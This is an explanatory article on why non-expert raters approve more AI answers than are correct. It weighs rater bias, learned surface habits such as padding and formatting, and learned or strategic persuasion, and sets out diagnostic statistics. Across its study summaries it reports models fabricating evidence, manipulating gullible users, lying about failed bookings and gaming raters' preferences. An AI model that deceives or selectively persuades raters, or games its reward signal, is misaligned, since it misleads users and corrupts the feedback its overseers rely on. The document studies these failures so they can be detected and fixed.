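# Why non-experts may approve more AI answers than are correct: explanations other than learned persuasion, and how to test them

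## What an approval gap is and what would count as learned persuasion

People who judge the answers of AI language models often accept some that are wrong. When a group accepts more answers than are correct, the difference is called an approval gap. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions, 50 of them correctly. A panel of doctors accepts 50 of the answers, so it has no approval gap. A panel of people without medical training accepts 63 of the same answers, so its approval gap is 13, and at least 13 of the answers it accepted are wrong.

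Developers use people's approval both to measure models and to train them, so they need to know what causes the 13 extra approvals. One explanation is that training on approval taught the model to persuade people of false things. Other explanations don't involve persuasion. The untrained panel may be more willing to accept any answer, or may like long answers. Each of these explanations can produce the same 63 approvals.

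### How human ratings train a model

The worry about persuasion comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge many of the language model's answers, usually by picking the better of two. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much. Over many rounds, the developer adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

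*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly raises only the score. Human ratings tend to rise too, since the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses, but correctness improves only as far as raters can tell right from wrong. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many rating protocols leave the criteria unstated, especially when the raters are domain experts, and the reward model has to infer them from the raters' choices. If raters prefer long answers, the reward model learns that preference in the same way as it learns their preference for true ones.

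Ratings should also be split by expertise, because the results depend on who is choosing. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a collection of paired answers that two people from each group had judged. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Some of the difference between groups may be deference. In a small exercise in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), specialists reviewed cases where they had disagreed with a model's scoring. They adopted the model's view more often on topics further from their own expertise, where a specialist can be nearly a layperson.

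### Measuring the gap

Four quantities describe the opening case.

| Quantity | Meaning | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (A) | Share of answers the group accepts as correct or good | 63% | 50% |
| Verified correctness (C) | Share of the same answers that is correct by a check independent of the raters, such as hidden tests or untimed expert review | 50% | 50% |
| Approval gap (G) | A − C, for one group | 13 points | 0 points |
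| Expertise difference (D) | Non-experts' G minus experts' G | 13 points | |

The check behind C has to be independent of the ratings. If the same doctors supplied both the expert ratings and the answer key, their approval gap would be zero by construction.

When both groups rate the same answers, C drops out of the expertise difference. Writing Aₙ for the non-experts' approval rate and Aₑ for the experts':

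D = (Aₙ − C) − (Aₑ − C) = Aₙ − Aₑ

So D can be calculated without an answer key, provided both groups judge the same answers. Suppose instead the experts received a harder batch, in which 40% of answers were correct, and approved 40%, while the non-experts received an easier batch, in which 60% were correct, and approved 63%. The approval rates differ by 23 points, but D is only 3 points, because the other 20 come from the batches' different shares of correct answers.

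*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from which we can calculate D. Three physicians, blind to the source, checked the same 70 ChatGPT-3.5 answers to hospital staff's questions about drugs for factual errors. The physician with one year of experience flagged errors in 45.7% of answers, the one with four years in 32.9%, and the specialist with 23 years in 55.7%. If an answer with no flagged error counts as approved, the approval rates are 54.3%, 67.1% and 44.3%. Measured against the specialist, D is 10 percentage points for the physician with one year of experience and about 23 for the one with four. We can conclude little about experience in general from one rater per level, but these results are a reason not to assume that approval falls steadily as experience grows.

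D is also ambiguous, because it is positive both when non-experts accept too much and when experts reject too much. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that physicians who knew which medical answers came from an AI system rated them less accurate than doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know the source rated the two about equally. An expert panel that knows it is grading an AI system could therefore produce a positive D just by being too strict. G = 0 does not prove good judgment either. The doctors in the opening case might have accepted 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, an error that shows up only when approval is split into a true approval rate and a false approval rate.

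### Four possible causes

Shekar and colleagues also measured approval among 96 laypeople, showing them a mixture of doctors' answers and answers by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which four physicians had already graded. The lay raters called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, they would approve 91% of the answers when only 50% were high-accuracy, a gap of about 41 points. The true gap is probably smaller, because "low accuracy" includes answers on which most of the physicians said only "maybe". These percentages don't explain why people accepted the weaker answers, a question that is still current although GPT-3 is long out of date.

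One of the study's printed examples can illustrate all four candidate causes. A patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. The AI says surgery may help but isn't guaranteed to. This section assumes that the doctor is right and the AI answer is wrong. The variations below are invented.

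The explanation that assumes least about the model is that it did nothing new and raters have a fixed preference for some feature of presentation. For example, a layperson approves the lung answer because it is one smooth sentence, while the doctor's reply reads like clipped notes. "Fixed" here means only that the preference does not depend on how the developer trained the model; it may be unstable in other ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. In their data, dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those were value judgments, not factual ones, but a preference for bullet points could be just as sensitive to the layout of the rating page.

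A learned surface habit also involves the model. Suppose that after RLHF the lung answer still contains its one mistaken claim but runs to five paragraphs with bold headings. The model now writes this way on every question, whether it gets the answer right or wrong. Training has reinforced a feature that raters like, so approval rises for both correct and wrong answers.

With learned persuasion, training changes how the model argues. The lung answer now cites a trial that never took place, or reasons that surgery must close the leak because it removes damaged tissue. Wen and colleagues describe such changes on reading-comprehension questions. After RLHF, their model fabricated evidence that raters found more convincing, and it defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans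 via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that some 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Without this information, a model can improve its score only by sounding right. They re-ran one setting with the problem fixed and a newer model, and this time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human ratings, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

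The strongest claim is strategic persuasion, in which the model persuades selectively, when the answer is wrong or the rater cannot check it. The invented trial would appear in the lung answer but not in an answer about something the rater can easily look up. In the nearest demonstration, the model selected by person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were gullible. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% and to behave properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target this way because the model usually knows nothing about who will grade it. With anonymous raters, the model would have to select by question or answer,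 so a test for strategic persuasion has to look for differences between questions or between answers.

Several causes can contribute to the same approval gap. Of the 13 points in the opening case, 8 might come from non-experts' preference for long answers and 5 from arguments that training made more convincing.

### Whether a wordy model already exploits its raters

Learned persuasion is hardest to distinguish from a learned surface habit. If a model became wordy because raters reward length, it is in one sense already exploiting them, since it has learned a habit that uses a weakness in their judgment to get higher ratings.

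Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give four criteria that help here and are meant to cover influence that no designer planned. A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior serves some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs or behavior. Under one definition they discuss, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it.

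Wordiness clearly meets the incentive criterion. It partly meets the covertness criterion, because readers can see that an answer is long but may not notice that its length influenced their judgment. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule can settle what a person must be unaware of, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses guilt trips to show that covertness can be a misleading measure of manipulation. The harm depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers that padding gets approved. If it increases approval of both equally, it does readers some good as well as harm, although in medicine approving one wrong answer can do more harm than approving several correct ones does good.

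The padding habit does not meet the intent criterion. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for a system that adapts its behavior to keep its influence, and padding that appears at the same rate in every answer shows no adaptation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers a looser reading, which would allow intent to be imputed to an AI system from its designers' aims or from the product's foreseeable effects. That would cover a model whose developer knew that raters overvalue length and trained on their ratings anyway. The looser reading may suit a court assigning blame, but the narrower one is more useful for finding the cause of a gap, because selective behavior can be detected in the answers, unlike a developer's foresight.

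So the wordy model exploits a flaw in its reward without yet misleading anyone by argument. Wen and colleagues make much the same distinction. They classify an earlier model, which had learned to write longer and worse answers for a reward model built on StackExchange upvotes, as unintended but not misleading. In practice, a habit can be recognized because it can be removed without changing the answer's claims. Shortening the lung answer to its old length while keeping the same claims should remove the extra approval.

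Some cases are hard to classify. After RLHF, the incorrect programs in Wen and colleagues' coding experiment had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters struggled to follow the logic and relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs passed. Readability is a matter of presentation, but here poor readability hid the errors. To call the change a habit, we would need to know whether the correct programs became equally tangled. Chandna and colleagues also note that the training setup capped programs at 384 tokens (fragments of words or code), which may have rewarded dense code regardless of its effect on raters.

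### Why the cause matters

A reasonable objection to sorting causes is that a patient who believes the lung answer is equally wrong whether smooth prose or an invented trial convinced them. The objection is correct for one decision, because anyone deciding whether to rely on non-expert approval today needs to know only the size of G.

Knowing the cause of an approval gap matters for repairing it and for predicting the next one. If raters have a fixed liking for something irrelevant, the remedy is to change the rating task. For careless judgments of citations, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* recommends clear rubrics and tools that help raters read the cited passages. If the model has learned a habit, such as writing long answers, the remedy is to change the reward so that length no longer earns credit, and the raters can stay as they are. Neither change does much to stop a model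 from inventing a trial. To prevent that, the reward has to depend on whether the answer is true. Wen and colleagues report that models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong.

Selective behavior is harder to repair because it can evade the fix. When Williams and colleagues used another AI model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models. The study used only simulated users, so it shows what can happen under such training, but not how often.

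The explanations also predict different trends over time. A habit of padding answers should level off once extra length stops raising approval. Williams and colleagues suspect that gaming of feedback will grow more sophisticated as training methods improve. If so, a gap due to persuasion would widen with each generation of models, and a gap due to strategic behavior would widen most on the questions that raters are least able to check.

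A fixed preference supports no such forecast, because it cannot make a gap grow by itself. Suppose the untrained panel's gap is 13 points for one version of a model and 21 for the next. If the same people judged the same questions under the same conditions and with the same preferences, then the answers must have changed, unless the increase is due to chance. They may have become longer, more persuasive, or less often correct. If the questions or the people differed between the two rounds, that difference could explain the 8-point increase with no change in how the model writes. A preference for long answers can still contribute, but only if the answers also became longer, and researchers would then have to find out why the new version writes longer ones.

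## Checking task mix, rater skill and reference answers first

An approval gap equals the share of answers that raters wrongly approve minus the share they wrongly reject. It changes when the share of correct answers changes, even if the raters and the model's writing style stay the same. Investigators should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately before looking at the length or tone of the answers.

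### Splitting the gap into two mistakes

Take a batch in which a share C of the answers is correct. Raters approve some share of the correct answers, the true approval rate (TPR), and some share of the wrong ones, the false approval rate (FPR). The overall approval rate combines the two, weighted by how many answers of each sort the batch contains:

A = C·TPR + (1 − C)·FPR

Subtracting C gives the approval gap:

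G = (1 − C)·FPR − C·(1 − TPR)

(1 − C)·FPR is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and C·(1 − TPR) is the share that are correct but rejected. For the doctors imagined earlier, who accepted 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.2. Both terms equal 10 percentage points, so they cancel.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same identity for AI models that grade other models' answers. Setting G to zero gives the level of correctness at which the mistakes cancel:

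C* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

Raters approve more answers than are correct when the model's accuracy is below the break-even point, C*, and fewer when it is above. The example judge in their paper accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so its break-even point is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. It would overstate the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time and understate that of a model that is right 90% of the time. The same holds for people, so whether they approve too many or too few answers depends partly on how accurate the model is.

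### When the tasks get harder

Suppose non-experts approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, while experts approve 90% and 10%. A developer then moves from routine questions to harder ones, and the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 30%.

| | 50% correct | 30% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts' approval rate | 60% | 52% |
| Experts' approval rate | 50% | 34% |
| Non-experts' approval gap | 10 points | 22 points |
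| Experts' approval gap | 0 points | 4 points |
| Expertise difference (D) | 10 points | 18 points |

D nearly doubles even though the raters and the answers' style stayed the same, because the harder batch contains more wrong answers and these two groups differ most on wrong answers. With these rates D equals 0.3 − 0.4C, so each ten-point fall in correctness adds four points to D. D becomes negative once more than 75% of the answers are correct. At 90%, non-experts would approve 76% of the answers and experts 82%, so the non-experts would look stricter.

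This example holds TPR and FPR fixed, but harder questions are usually harder to judge as well. If the non-experts' FPR also rose from 0.4 to 0.5 on the harder batch, they would approve 59% of it and D would reach 25 points. Harder questions can therefore widen the gap both by producing more wrong answers and by making each one harder to catch. The surest way to rule this out is to have both versions of a model answer the same questions.

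### When only the subtle errors are left

Comparing models on the same questions can still mislead. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and the first to disappear may be those that raters found easiest to spot.

Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are wrong, 30 with obvious errors and 20 with subtle ones. Raters approve 10% of the answers with obvious errors and 70% of those with subtle errors, so they approve 3 + 14 = 17 wrong answers, an FPR of 34%. The developer then fixes 25 of the answers with obvious errors. Raters approve an average of 0.5 + 14 = 14.5 of the 25 wrong answers that remain, an FPR of 58%. The FPR has risen by 24 points even though no error became more convincing.

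People now accept fewer wrong answers than before, though a reader might conclude from the two FPRs alone that the new model had learned to mislead. If TPR stays at 0.8, the approval gap falls from 7 points to slightly below zero because correctness has risen to 75%.

A model that disguised its errors would produce a similar jump in FPR. Suppose training fixed nothing but turned those 25 obvious errors into subtle ones. Raters would then approve 32 of the 50 wrong answers, an FPR of 64%, and the gap would grow to 22 points. The two cases differ in the number of subtle errors per 100 answers, which stays at 20 if the obvious errors are fixed and rises to 45 if they are disguised. Comparing FPR only within the "subtle" group would miss the disguise, because the rate there is 70% throughout. An investigator therefore needs both the FPR for each kind of error and the number of errors of each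 kind. Someone other than the raters has to sort the errors, since defining a subtle error as one that raters missed would make the argument circular. Wen and colleagues took a different precaution and looked separately at questions that their model got wrong both before and after training.

An experiment with AI judges instead of human raters shows how much error rates can depend on whose answers are being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark exam answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and measured each judge by TPR − FPR, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, largely because it accepted so many of Gemma's wrong answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts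 put it 12.7 points behind.

The usual remedy for a biased judge made this worse. Rearranging the identity above gives an estimate of correctness from approval:

C = (A − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Fiedler estimated a single true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for the judge and used them to correct both models' scores. The corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind the other model. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so the smaller that difference is, the more it magnifies any error in the rates. Fiedler trained neither model against the judge, so a difference in FPR between two models is weak evidence that either adapted to its raters. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality differed less between the models, and the difference could have been due to chance.

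### Discrimination and lenience

Non-experts may approve more wrong answers because they can't tell them from correct ones, or because they are more willing to approve any answer. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that raters form an impression of how right each answer seems and approve it if that impression passes some threshold. Correct answers seem more right on average, but some wrong answers seem more right than some correct ones.

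Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. The measure of lenience, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and it is negative when the rater is lenient.

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½[z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the non-experts above, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. The experts' d′ is 2.56 and their c is 0. These non-experts are therefore worse than the experts at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and also more inclined to approve.

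The table adds a few variations.

| Case | TPR | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts at the start | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| All answers seem better to them | 0.87 | 0.52 | 1.08 | −0.59 |
| Only wrong answers seem better to them | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Mixed errors, before the obvious ones are fixed | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1.25 | −0.21 |
| Mixed errors, afterwards | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.64 | −0.52 |

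If c falls while d′ holds steady, raters are approving both correct and wrong answers more often. A surface habit learned by the model would have this effect, and the pattern is evidence against persuasion confined to wrong answers. But new instructions to approve when unsure would produce the same result even if the model hadn't changed.

A drop in d′ is just as ambiguous. Persuasive wrong answers and fixing the obvious errors both lower it, as the last two rows show, and tired raters would too. A rise in TPR alone raises d′, and may mean only that the model's explanations have become clearer. The two measures can rule out some explanations, but identifying the cause also requires knowing what changed between the two measurements.

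Interpretation is easier in laboratory studies because the experimenter controls what people see. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that paying people differently for hits and false alarms moves their threshold but leaves their sensitivity unchanged. The paper then tries a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, as a counterpart to that threshold. The analogy fails because changing the temperature also changes the answers, so the measures of threshold and sensitivity both move. Comparing two versions of a model raises the same difficulty. The raters judge different answers each time, so a more negative c need not mean that they have become more lenient. Having one group judge both versions' answers, in mixed order and without labels, at least rules out a change in the raters.

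Both measures also rest on the assumption that impressions of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out, which cannot be tested with only one TPR and one FPR. They are best read as summaries and reported alongside the two rates.

### Flaws that laypeople miss without any training on them

In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), lay raters overlooked a flaw that nobody had trained the model to hide from them. In the September 2026 version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once after a short instruction to act as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

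The researchers separated three things a reply can do: soothe the writer, reframe the situation, and endorse the writer's own view of what happened and who is to blame. Telling someone that a colleague clearly doesn't respect them, based on one unanswered message, would be endorsement. Both personas soothed more than the default did. The friend persona endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist persona endorsed less and reframed more.

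Two clinically trained annotators then coded 60 replies, and 94 American adults rated those 60 and 30 others, with about three lay ratings for each reply. The lay majority detected 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both clinicians had confirmed. When the clinicians agreed that endorsement was absent, the lay majority agreed with them 86% of the time. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the average ratings were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

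The difference between the personas came from a one-line instruction, and the model was never trained on these raters' judgments, so training on their approval can't explain the flaws they missed. People can miss a flaw, and find the reply about as helpful as one without the flaw, because it is hard to spot or because they don't consider it a flaw.

The d′ and c values calculated from the detection rates suggest that lay raters distinguished presence from absence about equally well for endorsement, soothing and reframing, but were more reluctant to report endorsement. A "yes" here means that raters marked a behavior as present, so a negative c means that they marked it readily. Endorsement, with 60% correct detections and 14% false alarms, has a d′ of 1.33 and a c of 0.41. Soothing, with 86% and 41%, has a d′ of 1.31 and a c of −0.43. For reframing, the values are 1.28 and 0.20. The reluctance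 to report endorsement fits Chi and colleagues' description of the pattern as conservative detection. Endorsement was also the rarest of the three, and people tend to report something less readily when they expect it to be rare. Clearer instructions might therefore help raters report some of the cases they missed.

The figures support only limited conclusions because, with just 30 confirmed instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Individual lay raters also agreed much less about endorsement than about soothing, which suggests that endorsement was difficult to judge, not just that raters were reluctant.

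The study doesn't establish where the behavior came from. GPT-5.6 had already been trained on human feedback, and earlier raters may have rewarded warm replies that took the user's side. If so, the friend instruction drew out a behavior the model had learned in that training. Testing this would require a version of the model from before feedback training. The clinicians also gave no helpfulness ratings, so the study doesn't show any difference in ratings by expertise. And endorsement is not always a mistake, since some of the posters had presumably been treated badly.

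Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three communication experts' ratings of 200 text conversations with crowdworkers' ratings. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another responded. The responders were human in all four datasets, so a model's training can't explain differences between the ratings. Crowdworkers still gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. Three of the 21 ask about faults, such as dismissing the other person's feelings, so a higher rating does not always mean more approval. But in nearly half of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, and no two experts disagreed in this way.

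Non-experts evidently show some leniency before any AI model can exploit it. We can't assume they are equally lenient about factual answers, where raters have something more definite to check, such as a wrong dose or a failing program.

### When the fault lies with the experts

Ratings higher than the experts' are not necessarily errors. For six of nine questions in one dataset, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had received the support. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the crowdworkers' and the recipients' ratings, which would make the resemblance artificial. Northwestern University's announcement, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), described AI models as much better judges of empathy than non-experts. That holds if expert judgment is the standard, but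 it is much less clear who is wrong if the standard is whether the person in distress felt understood.

Answer keys for factual questions contain mistakes. Suppose 55 of 100 answers are correct, but the key wrongly marks five of them as incorrect. Non-experts with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4 approve 62 answers, so their true gap is 7 points, but it measures 12 against the faulty key. Their FPR also appears to be 0.44, because they approved four of the five mismarked answers and those now count as false approvals. D stays the same, provided both groups rated the same answers and the experts did not consult the key. A large G with a small D is therefore a reason to suspect the key.

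Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, found such a fault by reading raters' comments. The 73 human raters each classified 48 uses of "they" in Reddit comments as meaning a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. The instructions counted "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many raters reasoned that such words are general statements and chose the unspecified category. Accepting their answer on three items raised the average accuracy of a selected group from 78.5% to 79.7%. The effect was small, but Hartmann decided to revise the categories because of it.

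Experts can also disagree among themselves. The two clinicians in the emotional-support study agreed on endorsement with a kappa of only 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting only the instances both confirmed gives a cleaner reference but leaves out the disputed cases. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* reports that pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 55% of comparisons between long research reports. Many of the disagreements involved ties, and agreement rose to 83% when cases where one expert saw a tie and the other saw a winner received half credit. One expert's preferences mostly followed how relevant and complete a report was, while another cared much more about whether citations supported the claims. With a panel of two or three, replacing one expert could change D noticeably even if the answers stayed the same.

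The depth of the raters' expertise also matters. The same paper compared specialists judging questions near their field (near-experts) with specialists judging questions they had written about their own research (deep experts). Overall preferences matched an AI judge's 65% of the time for near-experts and 57% for deep experts. On some criteria the deep experts agreed with the AI judge more often, and each condition covered only 20 to 25 questions. Still, an "expert" panel working slightly outside its subject may share some of the non-experts' errors, and D would then understate how many errors real experts could catch.

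The "expert" label may be unrelated to a rater's skill. Hartmann recruited crowdworkers who had declared expertise in "English language" on the recruitment site and others who had not. The self-declared experts were 68.5% accurate and the non-experts 69.0%. Seven local students, chosen for their good results in linguistics classes, reached 80.8%, though with so few students the difference from the crowdworkers was not statistically significant. Hartmann suspects that people did not take "English language" to mean linguistics.

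Misclassifying raters' expertise usually makes the measured D smaller. If half of the supposed experts judge as laypeople do, a true D of 10 points will be measured as 5. If a study still finds a large D between groups whose skill does not differ, expertise is not the reason, and the investigator should check whether the groups differed in pay, instructions or time allowed.

### Checks to run before testing for style

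The order below puts the cheapest checks first, along with those that could make the later ones meaningless.

1. Confirm that both groups judged the same answers under the same instructions and time limits. If they didn't, compare them only on the answers they share.

2. Test the raters on separate questions with known answers and use the results in place of job titles or self-description. The test questions must be separate. Hartmann's selected group, for example, included only the more accurate half of the eligible participants, so its 78.5% average was bound to look good.

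3. Have specialists recheck the answer key without seeing the ratings. They should review the items on which many raters contradict the key, plus a random sample of the rest. Rechecking only the disputed items can move the result in the raters' favor but never against them.

4. Report TPR and FPR for each group and each version of the model, with confidence intervals. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 answers with known labels were needed to estimate a model's accuracy to within an interval ten points wide. Fiedler adds that when TPR − FPR is low, or differs clearly between models, the right response is to weaken the claim and not to shop for a more favorable estimate.

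5. Calculate the gap that the old rates predict at the new level of correctness. Take the non-experts whose gap was 10 points when half the answers were correct. Correctness falls to 30%, and they now approve 58% of the answers, a gap of 28 points. Their old TPR and FPR predict 52% approval and a gap of 22. Of the 18-point increase, 12 points come from the larger share of wrong answers, and 6 come from a change in how often raters approve correct or wrong answers.

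6. Sort the wrong answers by kind of error, using people who have not seen the ratings, and compare both the number of each kind and its FPR. If the 6 points disappear once the mix of errors is held constant, and subtle errors have not become more common per 100 answers, no change in style is needed to explain them. If they persist, compare the answers themselves, beginning with their length and formatting.

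## Testing for length and formatting preferences

In the last example, the larger share of wrong answers did not account for six points of the rise in the non-experts' approval gap. If those six points remain after investigators hold the mix of errors constant, the next step is to examine the answers themselves. Length and layout are the easiest features to check, because a script can count words, headings and bold phrases. The counts are harder to interpret. Longer answers often contain more information, so raters who approve them may like the length itself or the extra information.

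### Why raters use length and layout

Raters who can't check a claim still have to judge it, so they use whatever they can see. A long answer looks thorough, and headings make it look organized. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models by the votes of people using the company's chat application. An answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI guesses that they saw the wait as a sign of deeper thinking.

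Whether raters should trust long answers depends on how often those answers are correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct ones are long but only 40% of the wrong ones. A long answer then has a 60% chance of being correct and a short one a 40% chance, so a rater with no other evidence should favor long answers. Now suppose training makes the model write long answers 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. A long answer then has only a 50% chance of being correct, but raters who learned the old pattern will still trust it as if the chance were 60%.

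Layout can also help readers directly by making the main claim easier to find. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped learners remember and apply the material. Those studies tested teaching materials, so they don't show whether bold text helps anyone choose the better of two answers.

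People also do not always prefer longer answers. For the Chinese benchmark in *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), people compared answers to two sets of prompts. The answers they preferred were slightly shorter on average, at 438 characters against 454 in one set and 437 against 446 in the other. In a separate collection labeled by people, the preferred answers were slightly longer (440 against 433). The preferred answers were clearly longer where GPT-4o did the labeling (458 against 394).

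AI judges can exaggerate a preference for formatting in the same way. In a small check in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the answer formatted in Markdown (the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text) in 57% of 60 verdicts, which is close enough to an even split to be due to chance. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Investigators should therefore measure these preferences in their own raters rather than use an estimate from an AI judge.

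### How style control works

The usual statistical tool, style control, comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added it to the site's ranking in 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

The ranking rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength, β, and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for each feature of presentation:

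P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. β_A − β_B is the difference in strength between the two models. Δ₁ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the number of bold phrases, and γ₁ is the weight of that feature. Δ₁ is usually measured in standard deviations (typical amounts by which answers differ). When an answer has one standard deviation more of the feature than its rival, its odds of winning are multiplied by the constant e raised to the power γ₁.

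If γ for bold text is 0.174, using one standard deviation more bold text than an opponent multiplies a model's odds of winning by 1.19. Against an equally strong opponent, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 54%. A model that always used that much more bold text than its opponents would lose about 30 points on the scale arenas use for their rankings when the ranking adjusts for bold.

Because each AI model has its own β, the bold term reflects the link between bold text and winning that remains after accounting for which models were competing, rather than just popular models' heavy use of bold. The adjusted ranking estimates how these votes would rank the models if both answers in every comparison had the same length and formatting. It does not show what would happen if someone added bold text to an existing answer, since answers with more bold may differ in other ways. The equation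 also leaves out correctness, because arenas have no answer key for most of what their visitors ask.

Li and colleagues found that length mattered more than any formatting feature. After they adjusted for these features, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They measured the difference in length relative to the combined length of both answers, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as nearly equal and 20 against 40 as a large difference. They also warned that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

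Arena, the organization behind the site, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, though only 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors had asked the model to mock them. In those cases, adjusting for tone would penalize a model for following instructions.

### What French voters preferred

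In the largest recent analysis of this kind, Zilinskas and colleagues used 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They included only votes in which the user picked a winner, and measured only the text on screen when each person voted. The table shows the change in an answer's odds of winning for each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, controlling for which models were competing.

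| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (within chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (within chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

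The bold figure falls from 27% to 11% because bold text, headings, lists and length tend to occur together. When a feature is tested alone, its estimate also includes the effects of the features that usually accompany it. Adding those features to the regression separates their effects, but the estimates then depend on which features the researchers thought to include. The last column covers somewhat fewer votes (127,092), but that hardly matters, because the bold figure for those same votes is +20.4% when the model includes only formatting.

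The effects are also modest. An 11% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%, and the 8.3% increase for length raises it to 52%. In the full model, the feature most strongly associated with winning was variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50. Zilinskas and colleagues don't treat this as a sign of good writing, since an answer can also score highly by using more topic-specific terms.

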